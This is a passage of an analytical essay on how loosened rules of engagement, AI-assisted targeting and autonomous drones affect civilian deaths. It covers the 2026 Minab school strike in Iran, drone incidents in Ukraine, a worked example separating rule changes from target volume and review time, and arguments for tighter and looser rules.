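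Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* highlights the investigation's finding that Airwars, a conflict monitor in London, had documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Palestinian health authorities counted more than 45,000 deaths over the first 14 months of the war, without separating civilians from fighters. The Airwars count is more useful for judging the rule because it covers individual strikes, but it doesn't show how many of the 136 strikes the old limits would have prevented, or how many killed more people than the officers who approved them expected.

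### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States has not published its rules of engagement, so public descriptions of them come mostly from speeches. At a briefing two days after the war began, Pete Hegseth promised "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement", according to Iran Watch's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). His remarks suggest looser rules but do not specify which limits changed.

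General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the same briefing that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the number reached 13,000 after a month. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing operations.

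Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many people can review targets at once and Caine said that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. Longer preparation allows staff more time for checks, but the information can go out of date before it is used.

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

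What investigators have found has reached the public mainly through leaks:

- In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike, in which it used a Tomahawk missile. Investigators did not yet know how outdated targeting data had reached Central Command.
- In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained warnings to check old intelligence again. Three sources said that officials had repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency".
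- The same month, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. There is therefore no full official account to compare with the leaks.

AI's role in the strike is also unresolved. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision.

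Petraeus may well be right, but a person who approves a target using an old record can make the same mistake as the software. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions that use AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

If the leaks are accurate, a looser limit on civilian harm was probably not the main cause, because any lawful ROE would have protected a working school full of children. The failure resembles the example of the clinic in the warehouse, except that at Minab people apparently carried on despite a software warning that the information might be old.

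People can trade a warning like that off against speed, so it works as a weight. Designers could make it a hard constraint by blocking any target with old intelligence until someone rechecked it. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could help if the system has new images or reports, but if it has only the old record, it can confirm only that the record is consistent.

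### Drones in Ukraine

The Patriot crews and the planners of the Iran strikes could, at least in principle, stop an attack. Some drones in Ukraine have attacked after their operators gave up that ability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two such incidents in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a commentary in favour of a treaty.

In the first, about two years before the commentary appeared, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. People had chosen the area, and the AI-equipped drones identified and attacked the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander who works this way has to be confident that no civilian, medic or surrendering soldier will be in the area when the drones arrive.

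In the second case, in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to get past a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that blame is hard to assign because the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

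The argument about blame is plausible, but the deaths seem to have come more from bad flying than from a wrong choice of target. A stricter definition of "propane tank" would not have saved anyone, but a rule that kept the drone away from occupied buildings along its route might have, if the drone could navigate well enough to follow it. Because the drone had no link, that rule would have had to be set before launch.

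The Pentagon once decided not to field a similar weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, even though it had passed its tests. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. Leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or flight time increased. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam. Resistance to jamming is also a large part of the appeal of unlinked drones in Ukraine.

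### Separating the rule from supply and time

Three things may cause civilian deaths to rise after a rule is loosened. The new rule may permit strikes that the old one forbade. Software may propose more targets, so that more strikes would be approved even if the rule had not changed. Or reviewers may have less time for each proposal and approve strikes that even the new rule forbids.

An invented force shows why the total number of deaths cannot tell them apart. On an ordinary day, staff propose 100 targets, reviewers approve 20, and each strike kills an average of 0.5 civilians:

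| Situation | Proposed | Struck | Struck in breach of the rule | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Five times as many proposals | 500 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Looser rule | 100 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Less time to review | 100 | 36 | 16 | 50 | 1.4 |

Each change raises daily civilian deaths from 10 to 50. In the last row, reviewers correctly approve the usual 20 strikes and also approve 16 forbidden ones, which kill an average of 2.5 civilians each. An investigator can identify the extra supply from deaths per strike, but that figure barely helps to distinguish a looser rule from hurried review. To tell those two apart, the investigator needs to know which strikes the rule allowed.

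The causes also affect one another. If ten reviewers work 12 hours a day, they have 72 minutes each for 100 proposals, but only about 14 minutes each for 500. The force can then keep 72-minute reviews only by adding 40 reviewers or striking fewer targets. A looser rule can relieve some of the pressure because simple limits are quicker to check, but reviewers then exercise less judgement.

The intensity of fighting also makes the comparison harder. More battles produce more requests for air support, and an enemy under pressure may move into towns. Governments also tend to change rules because the fighting has changed, as Israel did within hours of the Hamas attack. A graph of deaths before and after the order would combine the effects of the rule, the larger war and the wider list of targets.

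The best way to isolate the rule's effect would be to check whether the old rule would have allowed each strike that officers approved after the change. In the looser-rule example, the old rule would have stopped 20 of the 40 strikes. This method works for any number of battles because it compares two decisions about the same strike. It leaves out indirect effects, such as staff proposing riskier targets once they expect approval.

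Armed forces could measure the effect of review time separately. They could give reviewers past cases with known answers, allow some reviewers 20 seconds and others ten minutes, and count the forbidden strikes each group approved. They could do this in peacetime without revealing any current ROE. Investigators auditing real decisions would need the approval logs, which are usually secret.

### The dispute over tight and loose rules

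One argument for looser rules is that waiting can endanger crews and the soldiers they protect. If the object above Kuwait had been an anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for certainty might have been killed. The same batteries had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they protected. After the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, another missile might have killed many soldiers while a crew asked permission. Counts of wrongful attacks leave out the deaths that prompt action prevented, so they make caution look safer than it is.

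Restrictions can also help the enemy. According to The Forward's summary of the newspaper investigation, a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an Israeli attack in 2014 after warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023 Israel struck without warning and killed him, along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Supporters of looser rules can cite the case as evidence that warnings can save an enemy commander, while opponents can point to the relatives killed when Israel gave no warning. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about how many civilian deaths the commander's death could justify.

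Hegseth made a broader argument at the March briefing, saying that American forces would fight to win and not waste time or lives. If looser rules shorten a war, they may save civilians as well as soldiers, even if some strikes do more harm.

Events in Iran do not support that hope so far. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This is evidence against expecting a large number of strikes to bring a quick victory, but nobody knows whether tighter rules would have worked better.

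Supporters of tighter rules also have a military argument. McChrystal believed that civilian deaths turned Afghans against the coalition and could lose it the war even if it won individual battles. Tighter rules can also prevent friendly fire. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three allied aviators, while the ballistic missiles that the batteries faced killed nobody. Requiring a second source of identification delays firing by seconds, but it can save a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

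Automation changes the balance only if it improves identification. CNAS argues that better software could reduce both civilian casualties and friendly fire. It suggests that such software might have stopped the overloaded crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, is more cautious. He told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing work can speed up the error. He also said that armed forces don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

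Much of the disagreement comes from treating all targets alike. A crew that may be under missile attack needs authority to act within a minute, and its commanders can make that safer beforehand with narrower classification criteria and working data links. But delaying a strike on a fixed building that staff put on a target list months earlier puts no soldier in immediate danger, and the building cannot move. Self-defence and speed therefore give very little reason to skip checking recent images first.
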